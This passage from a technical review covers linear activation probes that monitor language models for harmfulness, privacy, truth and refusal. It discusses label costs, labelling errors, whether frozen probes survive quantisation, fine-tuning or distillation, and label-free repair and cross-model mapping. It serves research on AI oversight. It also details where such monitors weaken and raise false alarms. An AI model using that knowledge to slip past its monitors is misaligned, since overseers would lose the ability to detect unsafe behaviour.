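A last-token probe has far fewer weights to learn than an all-layer probe, so it makes better use of a few labels. For truth judgement on Qwen2.5-7B, its halfway point was 99 labels, compared with 2,132 for the all-layer probe. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the halfway points were 15 and 243. Past the halfway point, the last-token probe improves more gradually, so Wu and Wei raise both B and D√N to the power of 0.61 in its label law.

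With enough labels, the all-layer probe outperforms the other probe. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas on Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters and predicted that the two probes would perform equally well at 9,300 labels on the 32-billion-parameter model. They measured the crossover at 9,100 labels.

They then tested the formulas on 200 random combinations of model and number of labels. The formulas selected the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A simpler rule, using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above, did so 68% of the time. When the formulas selected the worse probe, the error was only 0.006 higher on average.

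The all-layer probe also gains less on large models. With a million labels, its AUROC for truth judgement was higher by 0.08 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. For short statements like these, a developer with a large model could reasonably save storage by using the last token alone. For longer conversations, however, McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token performed consistently poorly.

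A compromise is to use one layer but learn how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. Wu and Wei tried this on three Qwen2.5 models. The last token alone worked better with 100 labels, but with 10,000 the learned weights were better by 0.025 to 0.046.

### How far to trust the formulas

Wu and Wei tested the formulas by fitting them to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicting the error for the next size up. At the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest of those models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

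However, the 72% applies to probes with about a million labels. When Wu and Wei counted predictions for every number of labels from 32 upwards, only 47% were within 0.02. A developer deciding between 500 and 5,000 labels would have to rely on the predictions for smaller numbers of labels, which are less accurate.

The formulas also predicted fairly well whether collecting more labels or moving to a larger model would reach a target error with less computing time. They were right in 33 of the 45 cases where the difference was clear, compared with 17 and 20 for two formulas adapted from research on language-model training. This could help someone who is free to choose which model to monitor, but a team that needs a probe for a particular model has usually made that choice already. The comparison also left out the price of labels.

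Before using the formulas, a developer has to find the constants for the model family and task, which vary a great deal. For truth judgement on an eight-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe's halfway point is about 140 labels in the Qwen3.5 family and 1,200 in Qwen2.5. Wu and Wei made predictions only where they had at least three smaller models to fit, and even three may be too few. Fits on three neighbouring Qwen2.5 models gave values of α from 0.10 to 0.28, and the estimates became stable only with about four models spanning a tenfold range of sizes.

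Many families don't have that many models. Wu and Wei could find only three suitable sizes of Ministral-3 and two of OLMo-3. A company with a new architecture may not have trained any smaller versions, in which case it must collect labels and train probes in the ordinary way before it can use the formulas.

Further training can also change the number of labels needed. Wu and Wei fitted their formulas on base models, but most deployed models have had further training. On seven instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, last-token probes for truth did better than the formulas predicted, by an average of 0.084, and this held at every size and number of labels. A developer who relied on the formulas would have collected more labels than necessary.

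For mixture-of-experts models, it isn't clear whether N should be the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The size law predicts an error of 0.028 using the total and 0.089 using the active parameters. The measured error was 0.044.

The most important limitation is that text labels can be reused across models. Wu and Wei introduce their work by saying that each new model requires new labels, but they used the same labelled texts for all 20 of their models. For text labels, the formulas therefore mainly help in deciding how large a dataset to build initially, or how much of it to process.

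With behaviour labels, the developer must pay for D again for every model, so a reliable forecast would save much more money. Wu and Wei didn't test this case. None of their models wrote the responses the probes judged, and each dataset contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a balance that is rare in a model's real behaviour.

### When the model rarely misbehaves

To find prompts that would produce unsafe responses, Bakker and Louizos had one model, Qwen3-4B, answer every available prompt. They then selected 1,000 prompts per dataset, aiming for a set in which 40% of Qwen3-4B's answers had been unsafe. On BeaverTails, however, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the three newer models' responses were unsafe.

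Suppose a developer wants 300 unsafe examples, enough for a balanced training set of 600. The expected number of completions needed is 300 divided by the rate of unsafe behaviour, which is 6,250 at a rate of 4.8% and 30,000 at 1.0%. Bakker and Louizos allowed each completion up to 800 tokens, so 30,000 completions could take up to 24 million tokens. A person or an automated system would then have to label every completion. Ordinary traffic isn't selected for danger, so unsafe responses are probably rarer still. At a rate of one in a thousand, the developer would need 300,000 completions.

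A probe may not need 300 positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim argue that a handful can be enough. But if 1% of completions are unsafe, collecting even 30 positives would take about 3,000 completions, and a training set of 600, the size Bakker and Louizos used, would contain about six. The developer needs more unsafe examples for testing.

With very few examples, it may be impossible to fit anything. *PRISM* (2026), which studies how to change the behaviour of tool-using models by altering their activations, tested this. The researchers made 700 attempts to collect labelled responses from each model at each of two precisions, 16-bit and 4-bit. They then repeatedly drew small subsets of their groups of prompts and measured how often their method still produced a direction.

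The method needs prompts that differ in how often they lead to unsafe responses. With eight groups, it produced no direction for the Qwen model in 12.2% of the subsets when the labels came from the 16-bit version, and in 1.1% when they came from the 4-bit version. With the same number of groups, it always produced a direction for the Llama model. The amount of data needed can therefore differ between models and between versions of the same model.

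Developers can try to get more positives from each thousand completions by using more provocative prompts, but the probe may then learn to recognise the provocation instead of the unsafe response. They can also run the model on unsafe responses that a person or another model wrote. They then only need labels for the text, but the activations come from text the model might never have produced.

### Letting other models write and label the data

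Few developers would pay people to label 30,000 completions when another language model can do it, and researchers now also use models to write training texts. This makes annotation much cheaper but introduces new errors.

One problem is that models write in patterns. Wu and Wei had Claude write more than half a million pairs of harmful and harmless requests, while a program tracked words that appeared too often on one side. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. For "own", the harmless side led by 14,815 pairs. Another round of editing roughly halved both imbalances, but a probe could still gain a little by learning these words. An automatic check also flagged the label of at least one request in 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because a supposedly harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei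 kept these pairs.

Synthetic texts may also differ from what users write. McKenzie and colleagues measured this gap by adding real examples from the kinds of data they planned to use their high-stakes probe on. As few as 32 of these examples improved the probe. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained only on real data.

Automatic labels can make the test too easy. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their test conversations as well as their training texts. They checked some of the labels by hand and found high agreement. But they also discarded test conversations that GPT-4o had rated as neither clearly high-stakes nor clearly low-stakes. An operator can't discard such conversations, so the probe may do worse on live traffic than in the test.

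Bakker and Louizos used Llama Guard to label behaviour, and they describe the resulting probes as distilled versions of this guard model. A high AUROC therefore means that a probe's predictions match Llama Guard's labels, including where those labels are wrong.

Such errors do the most damage when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose 300 of 30,000 completions are unsafe, and a guard model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 594, so more than two-thirds of the training examples labelled "unsafe" would be safe. The developer might not notice, because the apparent rate of unsafe responses would be 2.9%, well within the range Bakker and Louizos found for newer models. These error rates are invented, and Llama Guard may do better, but a developer should measure its actual error rates before training on its labels.

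A person could correct the false alarms by reading only the 864 flagged completions, but would have to search through the other 29,136 to find the 30 unsafe ones that the guard missed.

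## Reusing a probe after a model is compressed, fine-tuned or distilled

The simplest way to avoid labelling activations for a new model is to keep the old probe unchanged. This is most likely to work when the new model is derived from the old one, because a frozen probe (one that nobody refits) then runs without any conversion. Researchers still have to measure whether its scores separate the classes, and the two main studies got quite different results. Duan found that ordinary fine-tuning often spoils frozen probes, while Tsatsos found that much heavier training barely affected them.

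### Twelve updates to two models

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four tasks, which Duan calls monitors:

- **Harmfulness:** harmful and harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset.
- **Privacy:** texts with and without personal details.
- **High-stakes:** synthetic prompts from matched high-stakes and low-stakes templates on the same topics.
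- **Refusal-compliance:** the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest.

Each monitor had at most 1,000 examples, with 30% set aside for testing. Duan took activations from six layers between 4 and 24, at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, and trained five probes per layer on different portions of the training data.

Duan then made or downloaded updated versions of the models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation. INT8 and NF4 store weights in 8 and 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ use other methods to compress only the weights, and W8A8 rounds the activations as well.

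The other seven updates used LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. Duan trained one LoRA adapter for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal details from text. Three more updates merged these adapters permanently into the weights. The last used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a model already compressed to 4 bits.

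Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan could complete only 2,520 of these because Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantisation methods.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
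| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantised models, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cells. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, to keep a model's outputs the same, which seems to keep its activations nearly the same too.

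Other researchers agree about quantisation. Bakker and Louizos saw no comparable drop from it, and Das and Fioretto, in *NeuroFilter* (2026), found that their privacy probes worked about equally well at 4, 8 and 16 bits. Some of a probe's decisions will still change. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and varied only the batch size and numerical precision at which the model ran. The probes' rankings stayed intact, but two to nine times as many decisions flipped as you would expect from the change in overall accuracy, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

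The fine-tuning figures rest on less evidence than their 1,680 cells suggest, because the cells come from eight training runs, four on each model. Duan did get similar results after retraining the safety adapter with other random seeds. The 720 merged cells are close to duplicates, because merged adapters spoiled almost exactly the same cells as unmerged ones. This overlap also shows that the change in weights causes the damage, not the way the operator serves the adapter.

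QLoRA's last place in the table is also weak evidence that it harms probes more than LoRA does, because Duan used it to train only a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three adapters with different purposes. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned models to refuse unsafe requests, ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC with both LoRA and QLoRA, and those on Qwen2.5-7B lost less with QLoRA.

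### Which monitors lose the most

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
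| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

These figures understate the effect of fine-tuning because they include the quantised models, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. Each monitor had 420 fine-tuning cells. At least 344 of the privacy monitor's (82%) must have had a large drop, compared with at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

Recall can fall sharply while AUROC barely changes. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC, but the share of positive cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. The recall figures are rough because most monitors were tested on only about 150 negatives. At that size, a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so one oddly scored prompt can change the measured recall considerably.

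Duan gives two reasons why the privacy probes were weak. Personal details are a fine-grained feature of the text, so the model may represent them along minor directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. One of the adapters also directly retrained how the model handles such details. The second reason can't explain much, because in a later test the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under each of three fine-tunes, including safety training.

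The refusal-compliance probes use text labels, as explained earlier, so their stability doesn't show that a probe for the model's own refusals would also be stable. Reusing that kind of probe would be harder, since safety training changes which prompts the model refuses. Duan takes the stability as a sign that retraining a behaviour needn't spoil the monitor for that behaviour, but none of Duan's four monitors uses behaviour labels.

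### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail because of drift or erasure, which call for different remedies. After drift, the model's activations still separate the classes, but along a different direction, while after erasure they no longer do. The 90-degree rotation in the earlier two-dimensional example is pure drift, since a new probe would separate the classes perfectly. If fine-tuning had instead moved both classes to (0, 0), that would be erasure, because no probe could separate them.

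The way to tell them apart is to fit a new probe to the updated model and see how much of the loss it recovers:

recovery = (refitted AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (original AUROC − frozen AUROC)

In 42 cells that Duan tested, the median recovery was 0.981, so most of the loss in performance was drift. At that recovery, a probe that had dropped from 0.85 to 0.75 would return to about 0.848.

A refitted probe might reach the old AUROC by using some other difference between the two classes, so refitting alone doesn't show that the original signal survived. A stronger test is to keep the old w and b and correct only the activations, which is also how Duan repairs probes without labels.

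### Realigning activations without labels

The repair needs the old model, or its stored activations, as well as the new one:

1. Choose a set of unlabelled prompts, separate from the test prompts.
2. Run every prompt through both models and store the activations from the same layer and token. Each prompt gives a pair, h from the old model and h′ from the updated one.
3. Fit a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h over all the pairs.
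4. For a new prompt, compute h′ on the updated model and score it with the old probe: w · (Ah′) + b.

In the two-dimensional example, A would turn the harmful texts' activation from (0, 2) back to (2, 0), and the old probe would again give a score of 2.

Fitting A requires no labels because the old model's activations serve as the targets. If the developer fits A by least squares, w · (Ah′) + b is the best linear estimate of the old probe's score on the old model, given the new activations. The realigned probe therefore tends to make the same mistakes as the old one. Duan fitted one matrix for each model, update and layer, so all four monitors at a layer could share it.

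Duan tried the repair on 216 cells, 54 for each monitor. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need it. Realignment repaired all of the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. Duan never needed the more involved remedies held in reserve, such as adjusting the scores, fitting a small classifier on a few labels, or retraining the probe.

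The standard for success was lenient, requiring a repair to recover only half of the lost AUROC, but the average results were much better. Across the three updates, the best label-free repair gave privacy probes an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan shuffled the pairs or replaced A with a random rotation, the probes got much worse. The repair therefore depends on knowing which activations belong to the same prompt, which is good evidence that the original signal had moved rather than disappeared.

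Duan doesn't say how the matrix was fitted. Shire and Kim tried two methods on other updates, and both preserved AUROC, though the frozen probes hadn't lost enough on those updates to need repair. Neither method reliably returned the false-alarm rate to the intended 1%. The rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 updates and fine-tunes with a general linear map, and in 13 of them with a map limited to rotations and reflections.

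### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained models to predict the change in AUROC before anyone tests the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements such as the distance between the average activations of the two classes.

Duan compared the trained predictors with simple averages, such as the mean drop for earlier probes at the same layer after the same update. These averages ranked the cells fairly well. When Duan withheld a whole family of updates, such as QLoRA, the averages had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the true changes (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.72 for the best trained predictor. The predictor's advantage was 0.09 when Duan withheld a single update and 0.05 when Duan withheld a monitor.

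For an unfamiliar model the advantage was only 0.03, and there were just two models to learn from. Duan also reported the best of 16 trained predictors but the best of eight sets of averages, which slightly favours the predictors.

The forecasts are meant for teams that can't recheck every probe. Rechecking a probe takes little effort with text labels. A forecast would save much more effort with behaviour labels, but Duan didn't test that case.

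### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos studied larger changes. He trained a probe on each of four base models, using the 450 prompts of XSTest. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's instruction-tuned chat model.

XSTest pairs each type of safe prompt with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos split the prompts into eight groups, each containing one safe type and its unsafe counterparts. He trained probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth, so a probe couldn't succeed just by relying on alarming words from its training prompts. He also calculated each model's "safety direction", the direction from the average activation of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones, and measured how far it had turned in each successor.

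| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model (AUROC) | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
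| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The changes in the probes' AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark of toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful, and the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

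A frozen probe can score higher on the successors than on their base models because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts more clearly. Wu and Wei found a similar pattern with truth probes in OLMo-3. Probes fitted to the further-trained versions made fewer errors than probes fitted to the base model, whatever the number of labels. Comparing a reused probe with one fitted to the successor is therefore a stricter test than comparing it with its own score on the base model. By that test, reuse lowered AUROC on XSTest by between 0.006 and 0.033.

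Tsatsos does not claim that nothing was lost. With only 450 prompts and heavily overlapping training groups, the data can't rule out a loss of 0.045 for the distilled maths model, and the true margin of error is somewhat wider than that.

### How a rotated direction can still separate the classes

A turn of 35 degrees sounds serious, but it removes less of the separation than one might expect. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal spread, and write d for the distance between their centres, measured in spreads. Then

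AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the classes form equally round clouds and the direction between them turns by θ degrees away from the probe, the probe picks up a distance of only d · cos θ.

The distilled Llama model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a class separation of d = 2.09. The old probe is at an angle of 35.1 degrees to the new one. The cosine of that angle is 0.82, so the separation along the old probe should be 1.71, which gives an AUROC of 0.886. Tsatsos measured 0.897. An angle of 60 degrees would reduce the AUROC to about 0.77.

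The old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation on all four distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% that this calculation predicts from the cosines. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to w, where it doesn't affect the score. This finding is tentative because it rests on four numbers, and the instruction-tuned models don't show it consistently.

Distillation generally turned directions unrelated to safety about as far as the safety direction. Tsatsos tested 38 of these, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model family.

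Most of the change in a probe's direction may happen at the start of a model's further training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for evaluation awareness at several stages of OLMo's training. The probe's direction turned by about 44 degrees from the base model to the later versions at 7 billion parameters, and by about 34 degrees at 32 billion. The directions were within 4 degrees of one another across the later versions, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reasoning training.

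### What the probes detect beyond the words

A probe that detected only alarming words would still work after a change of model, because the prompts' words stay the same. To test whether the probes did this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which counts sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes had 0.878 to 0.931, so they used something besides wording.

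On OR-Bench the advantage was much smaller. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. The Llama probe's lead of 0.03 is within the margin of error.

The probes also raised many false alarms. Tsatsos used their default threshold, a score of zero, at which a probe rates a prompt as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. At that threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful. The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process and may contain mistakes, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain so many false alarms. The probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

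On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts, though their AUROC had barely changed. Shire and Kim found the same pattern with a threshold chosen to flag 1% of benign prompts. After the update from Mistral-7B's base model to its instruction-tuned version, the probe flagged 15% of them, while its AUROC fell by less than 0.006. This probe would have met Duan's criteria, which are based only on AUROC.

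### Why the two studies disagree

The results nearly agree on the prompts that both studies used. Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, by far the most stable of the four, uses XSTest, the set on which Tsatsos trained all his probes. Tsatsos did not test a privacy probe, the kind that failed most often for Duan.

But XSTest can't be the whole explanation. The Bakker and Louizos probes that lost 8 to 10 points after refusal training were also XSTest probes, while probes based on distances to shared examples lost much less. Probes trained on other data have also stayed accurate after updates. Shire and Kim used a second safety dataset and WildGuardMix, the source of Duan's harmfulness monitor. In their 18 tests of released models, no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that truth probes from the base version of Mistral-7B were about as accurate on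 the instruction-tuned version as that version's own probes, or more accurate.

The type of update may matter more. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, mostly tested models that developers had trained broadly and released. Duan, like Bakker and Louizos, trained small adapters, several of them for a single narrow purpose. The lighter training did more harm, which is odd, but the amount of training seems to be a poor guide to the harm. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the probe's false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25. The content of the training mattered a great deal, since after training on a safety dataset the rate missed its target by five to six times as much (on a logarithmic scale) as after the same number of steps on general instructions. Yet the median loss of AUROC across these runs was only 0.009, against 0.037 for Duan's LoRA cells,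 and Shire and Kim can't account for the difference.

Old probes don't always work on released models either. When Das and Fioretto moved their privacy probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, accuracy fell at most layers, although it held up at several later ones. This suggests that privacy probes are fragile under broad training too.

The studies also took activations from different token positions. Duan used the last token of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer, where fine-tuning may have a particularly strong effect. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, from OLMo-2's base model to its first fine-tuned version, AUROC rose by 0.003 with activations averaged over the user's message and fell by 0.048 with those from the last template token. They also reselected the layer for the second measurement,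 so the choice of token may not be the only cause of the difference.

Duan's results include weak layers as well as strong ones, while Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the old model, as did Shire and Kim. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw losses of up to 0.106 AUROC. But when Tsatsos used the safety direction itself as a probe, he found no loss above 0.030 at any layer, so layer selection can't explain his results.

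To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time on the same models. They could start with Tsatsos's four base models, whose distilled and instruction-tuned successors are already public, and train Duan's three adapters on each base model with several random seeds. On every base model, they would fit probes for all four of Duan's monitors, using the same number of labels for each. They would fit one set to the last token of the chat template and another to the average of the last eight raw tokens, then test both at every layer of every successor.

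If the task explains the failures, privacy probes should also fail on the distilled models, and XSTest probes should still work on the models with adapters. If narrow training explains them, most probes should degrade on the models with adapters, whichever tokens they use, and few should degrade on the released successors. If reliance on the last token explains them, averaging over eight tokens should remove most of the losses on the same models. The experiment needs no new annotation, because all four monitors use text labels, and only the small adapters still need training.

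## Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Duan repaired frozen probes by fitting a matrix between the activations of a model and those of its fine-tuned version. A developer can fit the same kind of matrix between any two models that can process the same texts, even if the models are unrelated or their activations have different widths.

### From paired texts to a new probe

The procedure is much the same as Duan's. The developer runs a few thousand unlabelled texts through both models. For each text, it stores the source model's activation, h_source, at the layer the old probe reads, and the target model's activation, h_target, at a corresponding layer. The developer then fits a matrix M and an offset b so that M · h_target + b is as close as possible to h_source across all the texts. To score a new prompt on the target model, the developer converts its activation with M and b and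 applies the old probe to the result.

The map runs from the target model to the source model because the old probe only works on activations in the source model's coordinates. It converts the new model's activations into those coordinates so the probe can use them.

A little algebra removes the conversion step. Write c for the old probe's constant, since b is now the map's offset. The score is

w · (M h_target + b) + c = (Mᵀw) · h_target + (w · b + c)

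The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the target model, with weights w_target = Mᵀw and constant c + w · b.

Suppose the target's activations have three numbers and the source's have two, and

- M has rows (0, 1, 0.5) and (−1, 0, 0), and b = (0.2, 0);
- the old probe has w = (1, −2) and c = 0.3.

Then Mᵀw = (2, 1, 0.5), and the new constant is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The map converts a target activation of (1, 2, −2) to (1.2, −1), which the old probe scores as 1.2 + 2 + 0.3 = 3.5. The new probe scores the target activation directly as 2 + 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

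Once the developer has computed Mᵀw, the new probe runs without M or the source model and takes no more compute than one trained on the target model. The source model only has to run while the developer collects pairs. A company about to retire a model could store its activations on a fixed set of texts and use them to fit maps for later models.

### Four kinds of map

| Map | What it can do | Reduces to one linear probe? | Main weakness |
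|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Any linear conversion and a shift | Yes | Overfits when texts are few |
| Ridge | The same, with a penalty on large entries | Yes | Shrinks directions that vary little in the texts |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | Yes | Can't correct stretching |
| Small neural network | Bends the space as well | No | Needs more data, and must run on every prompt |

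Least squares finds the M and b that minimise the sum of ‖h_source − M h_target − b‖² over the texts. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target and Llama-3.1-8B as the source, M has 4,096 rows of 3,584 entries, or 14.7 million numbers. Each row predicts one of Llama's coordinates from all of Qwen's. With fewer than 3,585 texts, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly, and most of them predict poorly on new texts.

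Ridge regression deals with this by adding α times the sum of M's squared entries to the quantity being minimised. The developer picks α by testing on texts held back from the fit. The penalty pulls the converted activations towards their average, which bunches the scores together, so the old threshold will usually be wrong. For a single probe, ridge gives exactly the same weights as training a new probe, with the same penalty, to predict the old probe's scores. The full matrix is therefore only worth fitting for several probes at once.

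Orthogonal Procrustes allows far less freedom. The developer multiplies the two models' centred activations together to get a table of how their coordinates vary together, factorises the table as U S Vᵀ (the singular value decomposition), and uses Q = U Vᵀ as the map. If the models have different widths, Q also has to drop some dimensions or leave some empty. Procrustes should suit small datasets because it has so few ways to fit noise, but it won't match two models well if they stretch their activations differently.

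### Maps between models of one family

Most early work on these maps was about steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, fitted a map between a single pair of layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oozeer's team judged the map by its effect on behaviour, for instance by replacing a model's own activation with a converted one and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed.

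Chen, Merullo and colleagues used a similar test in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). In model stitching, one model processes a text up to some layer, a map converts the activations, and a second model finishes the computation. If the second model still predicts the next token well, the map has preserved most of the information needed for that prediction.

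They fitted linear maps with offsets in both directions at once, and added a penalty whenever converting an activation there and back failed to return the original. These are the increases in next-token prediction loss, compared with the model that finishes the computation working alone:

| Pair | Smaller model starts, larger finishes | Larger starts, smaller finishes | Larger to smaller and back |
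|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | 13% |

Mapping activations from the smaller model to the larger and back lost less than 1% in all three pairs. Mapping from smaller to larger is harder because the map can't recover information that the smaller model never computed. In the most common kind of upgrade, the new model is the larger one, so moving the probe requires a map in the easier direction, from larger to smaller.

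Chen and colleagues tested that case by training probes on Pythia-70M and applying them, without refitting, to converted activations from Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the result does not show that a probe for deception would do as well.

The researchers also tested how well individual features transfer, using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active only occasionally. They called a feature structural if it stayed active when another language model rewrote a sentence with different content but the same grammar (a feature for the last comma in a list, say), and semantic otherwise. They then checked whether each feature affected next-token predictions similarly in GPT-2 small and, after conversion, in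 GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Harmfulness and deception are matters of content, so a good average across features is weak evidence that a particular safety probe will still work after transfer.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) suggest why linear maps should work. They hypothesise that if two models share a tokeniser and training data, some linear map with an offset approximately converts the activations at some layer of one into those at some layer of the other. They imagine a large common space of features, with each model keeping a lower-dimensional projection of it. If u is a text's position in the common space and P₁ and P₂ are the two models' projections, their activations are P₁u and P₂u, ignoring offsets. When P₁ can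 be inverted, the map from the first model to the second is P₂P₁⁻¹.

This picture also explains when a map should fail. Suppose the common space has three features: harmfulness, language and text length. The source model keeps harmfulness and language, while the target keeps harmfulness and length. A map from target to source can recover harmfulness exactly, but it can only estimate language from any correlation with harmfulness and length in the texts. A harmfulness probe would therefore transfer through the same map that fails for a language probe.

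Bello and colleagues support the hypothesis by showing that the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B are linearly related, much more closely than random matrices of the same size. They also used directions learned on Gemma-2B to steer Gemma-9B, for instance to make it write about dogs.

Each study compared only models from a single family that shared a tokeniser, so neither gives direct evidence about moving a probe from one company's model to another's. Chen and colleagues leave that question to later work.

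### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Much of the evidence for activation maps comes from steering, but a map that transfers a steering vector between models will not also transfer a probe unless the map is a pure rotation or reflection.

A steering vector is a displacement δ that changes the source model in the desired way when added to its activations. The matching displacement in the target model is the linear part of the source-to-target map applied to δ. The map's offset cancels because it shifts the activations before and after steering by the same amount. A probe turns activations into scores, so it transfers by the transpose of the target-to-source map, as derived above.

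Suppose the target model triples the first coordinate of every activation, so (x, y) becomes (3x, y). The probe w = (1, 1), which gives the score x + y, must become (1/3, 1) to give the same score, while the steering vector (1, 1) must become (3, 1) to have the same effect. If we moved the probe by the steering rule, the score would be 9x + y, which depends mostly on the first coordinate. Under a rotation, both rules give the same vector, so Procrustes needs only one map for probes and steering vectors.

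Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, which come from three companies. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences, using each sentence once in full and once cut in half, and chose the penalty using another 3,200 texts. They built the maps without any labels or any of the texts used to test the probes.

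The probes detected whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was true and whether a Yelp review was positive. Each probe was the difference between the two classes' average activations, adjusted for how much activations varied within each class. On their own models, they had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

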